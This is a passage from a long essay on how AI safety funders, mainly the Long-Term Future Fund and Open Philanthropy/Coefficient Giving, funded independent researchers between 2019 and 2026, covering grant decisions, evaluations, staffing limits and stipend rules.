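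Gleave saw more value in grants that the fund could explain, because explanations let donors hold managers accountable and because donors will reasonably give less to a fund they understand less. He acknowledged that his taste in grants was more conservative than some other people's. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, thought the LTFF might be slightly too cautious, and was considering a separate fund for donors who wanted grants that were easier to understand. But he also thought that some of the April 2019 grants had been bad and that some of the public criticism was right. According to one answer given on the fund's behalf, it received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little.

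Nearly all the November 2020 grants had gone to individuals, so any caution the managers felt affected which individuals they chose rather than whether to fund individuals at all. A researcher with publications and good references is a safer choice than someone with an unfamiliar idea and no results yet. The pressure Habryka described would have been hardest on people like the three "deconfusion" researchers Zhu had supported in 2019.

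### Two grants in May 2021

John Wentworth and Adam Shimi both received money for independent alignment research in the next round. The managers' reasons had little in common.

Wentworth's $35,000 was for developing tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a simplified idea, such as "tree", that leaves out most of the detail of the things it covers. The hypothesis is that human abstractions reflect natural properties of the world, so any trained AI model would probably arrive at similar ones. If so, there may be a real chance that models will learn the concepts people care about without much special effort.

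Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one didn't score it. Even if the fifth voter had given the lowest possible score, −5, the average would have been 3.0, above the threshold of 2.5.

Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher and guest manager that round, explained the grant. Hubinger found the project very exciting, and the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski also thought highly of Wentworth's work. But Hubinger would have supported Wentworth even without liking the project. Hubinger argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to follow ideas that others don't find exciting.

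Academic tenure protects a researcher from having to justify each new project, which is a real argument for long-term independent funding. But Wentworth's grant was $35,000 with no promise of renewal. Hubinger gave the same reason for a $3,273 grant to David Reber, who planned to work with Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford with a strong record. The principle was to trust people who had done good work, wherever they did it. Habryka had reasoned similarly about David Manheim, who received $80,000 for a group studying how different risks from AI fit together. When the fund first supported Manheim in 2019, Habryka wasn't excited by his project but trusted his judgment, and preferred giving him the freedom to use it over having him take an unrelated job such as teaching.

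Shimi had recently finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing, in which many computers work on a problem together. He received $60,000 for a year to explain existing alignment research and to define precisely what it means for a system to pursue a goal, a property called goal-directedness. Gleave liked his literature review on goal-directedness and thought that imprecise language caused a lot of confusion in AI safety.

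Gleave wrote that he tended to set "a fairly high bar" for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He gave three reasons for making an exception for Shimi. Shimi's doctorate had given him research experience, so he was more likely to make progress with little oversight. Hubinger was mentoring him informally for about an hour a week, which provided some accountability and an outside view. Shimi also wanted to join an organization eventually but had found it unusually hard to get a position during the pandemic. Hubinger did not take part in the vote because he was mentoring Shimi.

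All three reasons made Shimi less independent in the sense that worried Gleave. He had learned to do research in a university, someone was checking on him, and he planned to leave independent research. Gleave's main concern was that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations, and that his record in AI safety was too short to show whether the field suited him better. Gleave could support this bridge grant without changing his mind about independent careers.

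The same report shows that managers applied the higher bar for renewals unevenly. Alex Turner received a third grant of $30,000, bringing his total to $90,000. Habryka didn't investigate it in much more detail because he had examined the previous two closely and the case was similar. He had become more open to Turner's line of research since 2019, and other researchers had told him it influenced their thinking.

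Tegan McCaslin also received a third grant, of $80,401, which was more than her first two combined. Eth's review was more probing than Habryka's. He read or skimmed both of her main pieces of research and thought they addressed ambitious, neglected questions but relied on too few data points. He wasn't convinced that working independently was her best option, and warned that independent researchers can lack feedback and that their work can go unnoticed because no organization circulates it. He thought McCaslin's work hadn't received the attention it deserved. His worries about independence didn't stop the grant, but he suggested that she share more unfinished work in public.

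In the same round, Gleave recommended two much larger grants that fit his preference for mentorship. Amon Elders received $250,000 for a doctorate, and David Krueger received up to $200,000 for students and computing at his new lab in Cambridge. Together, the two grants made up more than a quarter of the round. The LTFF expected to recover up to $120,000 of Krueger's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

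### Was the fund sceptical of independent researchers?

The managers' differences led to a public argument a month later. Vollmer, posting as Jonas_ (2021), announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that the LTFF would accept applications all year round. He also remarked that great grants were hard to find. A forum user called xccf replied that it might only be hard to find grants the managers liked. As evidence, xccf said that the managers had repeatedly expressed scepticism about independent researchers, although an outside evaluation had found that these researchers did better than organizations.

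Habryka said this was definitely not an accurate summary of his view, and probably not of his colleagues' views. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. He took Gleave's "fairly high bar" to mean some hesitation, but not general scepticism. He thought many great things would come out of independent research, but that for some people it was "a pretty big trap" that would waste their abilities and might lead to some pretty bad experiences.

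Vollmer added that he thought the fund's highest-rated grant ever had gone to an independent researcher. He probably had Wentworth in mind. He said the managers worried that independent research is very hard, psychologically and intellectually, and didn't want to pay someone to do it if that person might do much better in an organization.

This sounded paternalistic to xccf. Applicants know more than a busy fund manager about their own psychology, their research interests and which organizations would suit them. Funders also hear too little criticism, because people who want money are careful not to offend them. These are good reasons for managers to doubt themselves. But managers see many people attempt independent research, while most applicants have only their own plans to go on and can be overconfident too. A fund also has to ask whether a grant is the best use of its donors' money, which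 it may not be even if it is right for the applicant.

If independent research could waste someone's talents, xccf argued, a doctorate could waste them for five to ten times as long, and the LTFF was suggesting that graduate school was the normal path by funding doctoral students whose work didn't bear directly on the long-term future. In xccf's view, the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant to fund such students as to fund independent researchers.

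In the EA Funds discussion, Habryka replied that he was already more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. But he didn't accept the arithmetic, because many students leave when a doctorate doesn't suit them, and someone who leaves after a year has lost only that year instead of five. xccf agreed and suggested telling independent researchers that they could also stop at any time and return the rest of their grant. Habryka thought the fund had done this a few times.

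He was also fairly confident that the fund supported far fewer people through graduate school than in independent research, though he hadn't counted. A rough count of the May 2021 grants gives some support for this. At least six paid for research outside an ordinary job, while three paid for doctoral study or topped up a student's income. The totals were much closer, at about $338,000 and $310,000 respectively, mainly because Elders's doctorate was so expensive.

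Habryka shared xccf's low opinion of graduate school, which made him an awkward opponent for xccf. Gleave wrote up the clearest example of what xccf was complaining about, a $41,869 grant to a student whose work hadn't yet focused on the long-term future. He defended the grant as an investment in skills and estimated about a 25% chance that the student wouldn't move to more relevant work within three years. It was wrong to call the whole fund sceptical of long-term independent work, but a researcher who wanted to work alone for years had reason to care which manager read the application.

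### Nuño Sempere's evaluation

xccf had cited *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an outside evaluation that Nuño Sempere published in June 2021 at Gooen's suggestion. Sempere looked at the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and compared what he found with what the grant was meant to achieve. He didn't contact most grantees, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could learn. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

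| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, without explaining the calculation. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected, and these received 41% of the money. If the six grants with very little information all turned out well, that 48% would rise to 74%. Sempere followed up on some of these six and found that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Missing results were often better evidence about a grantee's online presence than about their research.

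Sempere kept most of his individual judgments private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. His published judgments include one about Robert Miles, whose average audience per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He counted this as more successful than expected, but he didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

When a reader asked, Sempere said individuals had done better than organizations, but there weren't many organizations. CFAR, MIRI and Ought had received only five grants across the two rounds, and he may have excluded some of those. It is also hard to tell what a $50,000 contribution to an organization's general budget achieved, while it is easy to see whether an individual's project appeared. The finding therefore does little to settle the disagreement with Gleave, who wanted to know whether the same people would have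 done better in a job.

Sempere wrote that most of the individuals with a research direction had visibly done well. The others seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. Only one of the grants was for upskilling, so he could say almost nothing about whether paying people to study works.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do also did significantly better. Sempere thought this might support a system in which people first work for free and get funded once they have proved themselves. That would reduce the fund's mistakes, but it would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid and remove much of the reason for giving newcomers small, risky grants.

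Sempere was at first disappointed by the success rate he found, then reflected that it might be about right for hits-based giving. One reader, however, thought the results were so good that the fund must be taking too few risks.

If two funds each make ten grants of $35,000 and three succeed at each fund, both have a success rate of 30%. If each success at the first fund is worth $100,000, it has spent $350,000 to produce $300,000 of value. If two of the second fund's successes are worth $100,000 each and the third is worth $2 million, it has produced $2.2 million for the same spending. A third fund that made ten grants and had eight successes worth $100,000 each would have a success rate of 80%, but it would produce only $800,000.

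A low success rate is encouraging only to someone who already believes that the safe options are worth little and that the failures came from attempts at something much bigger. Sempere was wary of that reasoning. If a grantee's value could fall anywhere on a wide scale, repeated failures would lower his estimate of it. The fund could choose between these interpretations only if it knew how valuable its best grants were. Sempere's highest category includes everything that beat expectations, whether slightly or a hundredfold, so one of the six grants in it could have been worth more than the other 22 combined.

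## Why Open Philanthropy mostly funded organizations, 2019 to 2025

The LTFF could specialize in individuals partly because Open Philanthropy was already funding organizations. When Habryka explained the LTFF's November 2020 grants, he said that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants smaller than about $300,000. He was describing another funder's habits, so his remark is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of people who worked alone. When Open Philanthropy's own staff explained their choices in public, they talked mostly about how few of them there were to assess grants.

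### How rare small grants were

Open Philanthropy made some grants well below $300,000, including some for independent research. It gave Jérémy Scheurer $110,000 for independent research on AI alignment and Adam Jermyn $19,231 for independent technical work in the same field. It also gave Daniel Dewey, who had once run its AI programme, $175,000 to continue a website about the dangers of AI and to propose safety experiments.

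Some professors and organizations also received small sums. Open Philanthropy supported Samet Oymak's research on keeping AI systems under control and helped pay for an AI safety office in Toronto. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, also publishes the grants. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* describes a grant that paid for a professor's project through a nonprofit.

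| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Jermyn | $19,231 | Independent alignment research |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $40,000 | Project led by a New York University professor |
| Samet Oymak | $100,000 | University research on AI control and oversight |
| Jérémy Scheurer | $110,000 | Independent alignment research |
| Daniel Dewey | $175,000 | Website and proposals for experiments |
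| Trajectory Labs | about $250,000 | Office space and events in Toronto |

These examples show there was no fixed minimum, but Habryka had said only that small grants were very rare. In 2023 Linchuan Zhang looked through the grants database and saw roughly 10 to 20 new grants a month in areas the LTFF also covered. That rate would produce many hundreds of grants over several years, so a handful of small ones is consistent with Habryka's claim.

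The database also makes support for individuals look rarer than it was, because Open Philanthropy often combined many people in one entry. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $1.84 million for its 2022 class, which looks like a large grant to an institution but was for eleven doctoral researchers over five years, or about $167,000 each. Early-career scholarships are also combined. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* gives a total of about $1.77 million for February 2021, and Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* gives about $4.78 million for a year later. Habryka's remark therefore describes research grants better than it describes support for students.

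An open competition for alignment projects gives a better idea of who received research money. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (April 2022) names 24 recipients, who shared about $14.5 million, an average of roughly $600,000. The total later rose to $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures. Twenty recipients are listed with an institution, nearly always a university, and the other four, who include Gabriel Recchia and James Payor, are listed without one. Those four may not all have worked alone, and their individual amounts aren't public, but their selection shows that applicants didn't need a listed institution to win.

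Open Philanthropy also gave different reasons for its two clearest grants to independent researchers. It classed Jermyn's grant as work on AI risk, and made Scheurer's under its programme for growing the effective altruism community, as part of a plan to bring more researchers into the field. A funder can make a grant like Scheurer's because it expects the recipient to become a good researcher, whatever it thinks of independent research.

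### Why scarce staff time favours large grants

Before making any grant, a funder has to read the proposal, learn about the applicant, check for conflicts of interest and arrange payment. Large grants need more checking, but a grant a hundred times larger doesn't take a hundred times as long. The invented figures below show what one person could do with 1,200 hours of review in a year.

| Type of grant | Hours per grant | Dollars per hour | Grants per year | Total per year |
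|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 to one researcher | 15 | $2,000 | 80 | $2.4 million |
| $300,000 to a small team | 25 | $12,000 | 48 | $14.4 million |
| $3 million to an organization | 80 | $37,500 | 15 | $45 million |

A funder with plenty of money should judge a grant by how much more good it does than saving the money for later, not by how quickly it moves money. Suppose a saved dollar eventually does one unit of good, a dollar given to the lone researcher does three, and a dollar given to the organization does 1.2. The researcher's $30,000 grant then gains 2 × 30,000, or 60,000 units, for 15 hours of work, or 4,000 units an hour. The organization's $3 million grant gains 0.2 × 3 million, or 600,000 units, for 80 hours, or 7,500 an hour.

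The funder should therefore review the organization first, even though it believes the researcher would use each dollar far better. On these numbers, the smaller grant would be worth the reviewer's time only if a dollar given to the researcher did at least 4.75 times as much good as a dollar saved.

A fund with little money and enough reviewers would make the opposite choice, because it would want the most good from each dollar. Two funders could therefore agree about every applicant while one funded organizations and the other funded individuals, so Open Philanthropy's grants are weak evidence of what its staff thought about independent research. How much this reasoning explains Open Philanthropy's preference for organizations depends on whether it was short of staff.

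### One person for technical research

Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, gave the clearest account of the reasons in September 2023, in a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*. The essay argued that the field was wasting good people because existing organizations couldn't hire them. Cotra wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy focused primarily on funding technical safety research. She had no team yet, although one person was due to join in October.

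The team had once been larger. According to Cotra, Dewey led the programme at first, and by about 2020 or 2021 three people worked on it under or alongside Nick Beckstead, including Asya Bergal, who worked half time. Beckstead, Dewey and their colleague Catherine Olsson left for other roles in 2021. For a while, Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, handled the larger technical grants and Bergal handled the smaller ones, until they also moved to other work.

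Cotra began making grants in late 2022, just as FTX collapsed. She spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them academics. After that, much of her time went to renewing existing grants and considering opportunities that Open Philanthropy's advisers had referred to her. She had not opened a general call for technical proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

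This left an unknown independent researcher with few ways to get funding. Renewals were for people who already had a grant, and referrals depended on knowing an adviser. The LTFF had faced complaints in 2019 that it favoured people its managers knew, but strangers could apply to it. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, under Claire Zabel, did accept open applications and sometimes paid for upskilling in AI safety, but someone who wanted to do technical research had no obvious place to apply.

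Cotra said Open Philanthropy had "a different and higher bar for funding someone to start an org" than for funding the same person's career change, doctorate or postdoctoral work. In its experience, new organizations often led to complications, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy hadn't had enough senior staff time to settle on a policy for such grants, so each one took more thought.

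Open Philanthropy readily funded established organizations and universities, and it was more willing to pay for a promising person's training than to help that person found a research group. Given Cotra's explanation, it is misleading to say that it simply preferred organizations to individuals. She didn't argue that researchers do worse without an employer, which was Gleave's worry at the LTFF.

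Open Philanthropy's spending grew despite a shortage of staff, which complicates the explanation. Cotra estimated that it recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023. This was considerably more than in each of the previous several years, although fewer people were doing the work. The shortage may have limited the number of grants much more than their total value, as in the invented example. Cotra thought that more staff could readily double the spending.

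### Good applicants whom Open Philanthropy never saw

Around the same time, the LTFF was asking donors for more money, and Zhang invited questions from the public. One reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund the projects that LTFF managers described as some of the best they had seen. Bergal, who by then chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, replied in a personal capacity.

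Bergal estimated that the overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes was around 10%. If that was right, Open Philanthropy had never had the chance to turn down most of the LTFF's strong applicants. Bergal guessed that the best projects were mostly direct work on AI safety, for which Open Philanthropy had no open applications. It still funded some individuals it found by other means, and Bergal thought it might support some graduates of the SERI MATS mentoring programme.

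Bergal therefore warned against concluding that a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Most of the LTFF's strong applicants probably hadn't been rejected by Open Philanthropy, which also limits the worry about adverse selection that Zhang raised the same year.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy couldn't take over the LTFF's grants even if it wanted to. He guessed that its community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff (roughly 45 to 65 each), while the LTFF made about 250 with the equivalent of one and a half staff (about 165 each). At that pace, Open Philanthropy would have needed four to six more people to handle the LTFF's grants. These were rough guesses, and Habryka had first put the team at three or four people making 50 to 100 grants, then raised both figures after Zhang questioned them. Zhang guessed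 that the two funders made a similar number of grants, but that Open Philanthropy's were 10 to 20 times larger.

Sharing staff with the LTFF didn't solve the problem either. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, said having an LTFF chair who worked at Open Philanthropy had helped less than one might expect. Open Philanthropy didn't want to promise to evaluate every good application the LTFF couldn't afford to fund. The two organizations were working out a system in which Open Philanthropy could look at some of these applications without being obliged to. Habryka thought the realistic solution was a large grant to the LTFF, and Open Philanthropy was by then matching donations to the fund.

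### Support for a person between jobs

Open Philanthropy's main programme for individuals paid people to prepare for a career. Early on, it was for people starting their careers and mainly funded graduate study, as *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future* announced. Open Philanthropy later opened the programme to people at any career stage and renamed it to match.

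Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* now also covers independent study, unpaid internships and time to explore a new field. A physics graduate could ask for six months of funding to learn machine learning and try some interpretability projects. People in any country can apply without a host institution or supervisor. They submit a budget, a CV, and a proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each, and staff sometimes follow up with a brief video interview. Short applications suit a funder with little time for each small grant.

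Applicants to the programme must explain how the activity will help them move into a career that could reduce catastrophic risks. Independent research can be part of the plan, but someone who wanted to work alone indefinitely would find it harder to explain what career they were moving towards. The programme also rejects some promising applicants who can get equivalent funding elsewhere.

The rules for recipients who find work make the purpose clearer. Under Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, someone who takes a full-time job before the grant ends normally returns the money for the remaining months. A paid temporary programme usually pauses the grant. In the guidelines' example, someone with a $30,000 grant for six months of study takes a half-time job for the last two months. They lose one month of full-time study, and can either make it up in a seventh month at no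 extra cost or return $5,000.

The programme presents four recipients as successes, and all four went on to organizations or universities. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree and joined Britain's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned to spend three to six months on introductory alignment projects, but instead accepted an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, which then hired him. Robi Rahman studied part-time for four months and later worked at Epoch AI, a research group, and then at MIRI. Cecil Abungu spent a year learning about AI governance on a grant from early 2020, well before Habryka's remark. A second grant supported his doctorate at Cambridge.

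These four people are weak evidence of the programme's success rate, because a funder naturally advertises the grants that went well, but they do show what Open Philanthropy counts as success. It was using grants to individuals to support them until an organization or university could take them on, much as Gleave wanted the LTFF to do.

Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship gave a small group of people early in their careers two years of support for whatever projects they thought would do the most good. This was closer to Hubinger's idea of tenure than most LTFF grants were, although it was for newcomers rather than people with a track record. Open Philanthropy has since closed the fellowship.

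### Independent researchers with an organization in between

Open Philanthropy could also support several people with one grant by funding an organization that worked with them. Good Ventures lists a $645,750 grant to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, for the research expenses of several alignment projects. Independent researchers were to carry out the projects, with alignment researcher Ethan Perez as their mentor. Open Philanthropy had to assess one host and one mentor instead of each researcher. The researchers received supervision but became less independent as a result.

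FAR.AI later received $12 million to make grants itself. According to its *Grantmaking*, the programme is open to both academics and independent researchers, but FAR.AI has so little capacity to evaluate proposals that it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record. All four grants it lists went to researchers at universities. Open Philanthropy had delegated the choice of grantees to FAR.AI, which faced the same shortage of reviewers and responded similarly, by relying on people its experts already knew.

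### Was the shortage of staff a good excuse?

Zhang was not sure that staffing was Open Philanthropy's real problem. Commenting on the same essay as Cotra, he wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was trying very hard to hire. People there who could probably have assessed technical grants well, such as Karnofsky, had moved on to other projects. He thought it might prefer to save its money until it had a better strategy. He also thought many other funders were guided by Open Philanthropy, which would make it harder for anyone else to fill the gaps in its funding.

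An organization with so much money has some choice about how many people it employs, so a shortage that lasts for years begins to look deliberate. Cotra answered partly by pointing to timing. She had been a grantmaker for less than a year, had started looking for staff once the emergency after FTX was over, and was joining a large public hiring round that autumn. This explains the delay in 2023 better than it explains why the previous team had disappeared two years earlier.

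Ozzie Gooen, the former LTFF guest manager, later wrote that Open Philanthropy had sent mixed messages about AI safety and had supported surprisingly little technical work. Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, largely agreed. He said it had had too few grantmakers to do more of this work over the previous year or two, partly because it had trouble hiring people with the technical knowledge. He was building a new team and expected to invite applications within a few months.

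Favaloro added that when staff tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. The LTFF, however, described first-rate projects it couldn't afford. It had reason to praise its applicants because it was trying to raise money, but the two funders may also have been looking for different things. A researcher with a promising idea and no finished plan can be ready for a $30,000 grant but not a $500,000 one. A funder that learns about projects from its advisers will also tend to miss people the advisers don't know.

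Another complaint was that Open Philanthropy and four other AI safety funders judged applications informally, without written criteria. It came in 2025 from the head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress. This critic had spent five years running public grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew they could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as they had promised. The funders saw the criticism before it was published, and several people offered corrections, but the critic thought none of them affected the main point.

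The complaint was mostly about AI policy, but it also applies to independent researchers. Without published criteria, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the funder disliked the idea, doubted the person or objected to the lack of an employer. However, a points system would be hard to design for alignment research because researchers disagree about what counts as progress. A funder that scored citations and previous jobs instead would make things worse for people outside universities.

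### The 2025 call for technical research

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published its *Request for Proposals*, the open call that Favaloro had promised. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if it received enough good proposals. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. For small grants, Open Philanthropy would usually need only some further information and a short video call to decide.

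Anyone could apply, including graduate students and people who had barely thought about AI safety before. Grants could cover computing costs and credits for commercial AI models, or salaries and expenses for a project lasting six months to two years. Open Philanthropy also offered money for new university labs, existing research nonprofits and new organizations, but it held new organizations to a higher standard and promised to examine them more closely. An independent researcher could apply for a salary under the project category, and the general terms didn't require applicants to belong to an institution.

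This was a real change from 2023, when there had been no call. But Open Philanthropy expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million, while the LTFF's average grant in 2022 and 2023 had been about $35,000. Spending $40 million at the LTFF's average would have required more than 1,100 grants, over four times as many as the LTFF made in its busiest year. Open Philanthropy also pointed individuals who wanted a career in the field to its transition programme.

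The choice of subjects probably mattered as much to some independent researchers as the size of the grants. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, such as tests of whether people can control an AI system that is trying to escape oversight. It set a high bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. The "deconfusion" researchers whom Alex Zhu had supported in 2019 would have fitted best in one of those two areas, so they would have faced a harder test even if a university had backed them.

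Open Philanthropy said its list of areas leaned towards subjects that its evaluators knew, and that these weren't necessarily the most important ones. Having more reviewers had made an open call possible, but their expertise still affected who could benefit from it.

There appears to be no public breakdown of how much of the money reached individuals. Good Ventures records an award from the call of $1.1 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to collaborate with outside researchers. Some of those researchers may have been independent, but Redwood would choose them.

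### The terms under a new name

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said its mission was unchanged and that it wanted to help more donors find and fund good opportunities. The new name made little immediate difference to individual researchers. The career programme still accepted their applications in 2026, and in May Coefficient Giving began evaluating them together with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own transition grants. The arrangement was to last several weeks, and Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions.

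Individuals could also apply to its call for AI governance projects, according to a *Request for Proposals* listing with a deadline of January 25, 2026. A separate programme for building up the field offers support ranging from small grants for individuals to several years of funding for organizations. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, written for the university's own researchers, puts its average grant at around $300,000. Habryka had given the same figure as a rough minimum in 2020, but an average allows for many smaller grants, such as six of $100,000 for every one of $1.5 million.

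Funding for technical research was less open. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* still lists the terms of the 2025 call, but applications are closed. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra, who had once handled these grants alone, had by then left to work on risk assessment at METR, which evaluates AI models.

Cotra's former team had also become more interested in new organizations. In 2023 she was hesitant to fund them and had no time to work out a policy. By 2026, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the team was offering trainees the chance to help it support founders of new organizations and to pitch neglected projects to possible grantees. With more staff, it could look for people to fund, and it was encouraging some to start organizations.

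## 2022 to 2023: expansion, the funding shortfall and a higher bar

In early 2022, independent researchers probably had more places to ask for money than ever. The LTFF was growing quickly, and the new FTX Future Fund had far more to spend. By July 2023 the Future Fund was gone and the LTFF had just under $1 million left, enough for about a month of grants.

### More grants and another funder

The LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That is about 20 grants a month, compared with about three a month in 2020. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. The fund accepted 37% of them, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance.

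Some independent researchers now received much larger sums. John Wentworth, whose $35,000 grant in 2021 had scored highly, received $180,000 for a year of research on natural abstractions. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, which amounted to a steady income. Other grants were much smaller, such as $745 to help someone take part in a training programme. The largest grant on the public list, $401,537, went to an organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

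By June 2022, about four months after opening, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth roughly $132 million. This was nearly eleven times what the LTFF paid out in 16 months, but very little of it went to individuals. The Future Fund's 119 grants of less than $50,000 totaled about $2 million.

The Future Fund's regrantors made 110 of the 119 small grants. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and the fund's staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. The fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69, only six for less than $50,000. An individual who wanted a modest stipend therefore did much better by getting a regrantor's attention than by applying to the open call.

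Regrantors gave more than 30 people money to develop their skills or change careers. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing. These grants ranged from $1,450 to $175,000, but the largest went to a law graduate to work on biosecurity at Johns Hopkins University, so it is a poor guide to what an independent alignment researcher could expect. More than 20 university students also received between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study.

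The Future Fund was "tentatively excited" about bringing in new people this way. It was mainly testing whether regrantors could find good projects that its own staff would have missed, and it didn't take a position on whether people should spend years doing independent research.

### Industry pay minus 30%

As grants began to cover whole salaries, LTFF managers often set pay at 30% below what the researcher could earn in industry. Habryka wanted a fairly objective standard that let applicants work out their own pay without a long negotiation.

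He wanted stipends to be high enough that talented people wouldn't take industry jobs instead of doing work he thought more important. But if stipends were too high, the fund would attract people who wanted an income without much supervision and expected to get away with showing little progress.

Caleb Parikh described the procedure in an appendix to the same payout report. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount; otherwise, the manager considered changing it, taking into account factors such as the applicant's track record. Managers were more likely to reduce a high request than to increase a low one, so an applicant who asked for too little might receive only that amount.

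For a researcher who could earn $150,000, the rule gives $105,000. But employees usually get health insurance and other benefits on top of their salary, so Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20–40% more. Without that, $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or 50–58% of industry pay.

The rule produced very different monthly payments, as these grants from 2022 and 2023 show.

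| Recipient | Purpose | Grant | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | Alignment research | $220,000 | 12 | $18,333 |
| John Wentworth | Alignment research | $180,000 | 12 | $15,000 |
| Garrett Baker | Alignment research | $96,000 | 12 | $8,000 |
| Chu Chen | Upskilling | $96,000 | 12 | $8,000 |
| Tamsin Leake | Independent alignment research | $30,000 | 6 | $5,000 |
| Iván Godoy | Upskilling and research, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | 6 | $1,000 |

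Chen received as much for a year of upskilling as Baker did for a year of research. This is consistent with basing grants on what people could earn elsewhere, because a software engineer gives up the same salary to study as to do research. Paying that much also made upskilling grants expensive, since the fund might spend close to $100,000 before learning whether the recipient was good at alignment research.

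Parikh argued that these sums were reasonable by the standards of the field. Some grantees could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and Parikh expected the grants to be lower than salaries at established AI safety organizations. Grantees also had less financial security, and they had no operations staff or office.

The 30% reduction partly made up for the fund's inability to supervise grantees. An employer can notice when someone stops working, but a fund that reads one report at the end of a grant can't, so it tries to deter people who mainly want the money. The reduction works best on people who could earn the full industry salary. If a fund manager overestimates what someone could earn, that person gives up little or nothing by taking the grant.

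In the September 2023 question session, Linch and colleagues said the managers also disagreed about unusually high stipend requests. Graduate students were a particularly awkward case. Paying them 70% of an industry salary would be expensive and look strange beside normal university stipends, but the university rate would leave them worse off than other grantees, even if their work was more valuable.

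### Turner's $220,000

Habryka used Turner's new grant to explain his thinking about pay. In 2019 the fund had given Turner $30,000 to spend less time teaching. It now approved $220,000 for a year of research, but hadn't yet paid it when the report came out. Part of the work was on shard theory, an account of how rewards during training shape what an AI system comes to value. Turner also planned to study the inner workings of systems trained by trial and error.

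Habryka still disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years, because Turner kept getting more interesting results than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong. He particularly liked Turner's recent work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity while it runs. The fund had already given Turner's five-person team $115,411 for that project.

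He didn't say what industry salary he had used to set the stipend. If he took off 30% and added nothing for self-employment, the salary would have been about $314,000. If he took off 30% and then added 20–40% for self-employment, it would have been between $224,000 and $262,000.

The collapse of FTX had made Habryka doubt the whole approach. Many good projects could no longer afford to pay people as much as before. He thought it might be right to cut stipends substantially and accept losing a lot of talent, so that the field would cope better with the next shock. But he was very unsure. Growing public concern about AI might bring in new donors, or it might bring in so many new researchers that pay would fall anyway, which he would also have welcomed.

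The fund could have made about six average grants with $220,000. A fund that believes a few people produce most of the value should be willing to give up those grants to support one of them, and Habryka clearly thought Turner was worth the money. The same salary rule is much harder to defend for someone with no track record when money is short.

### How the money ran short

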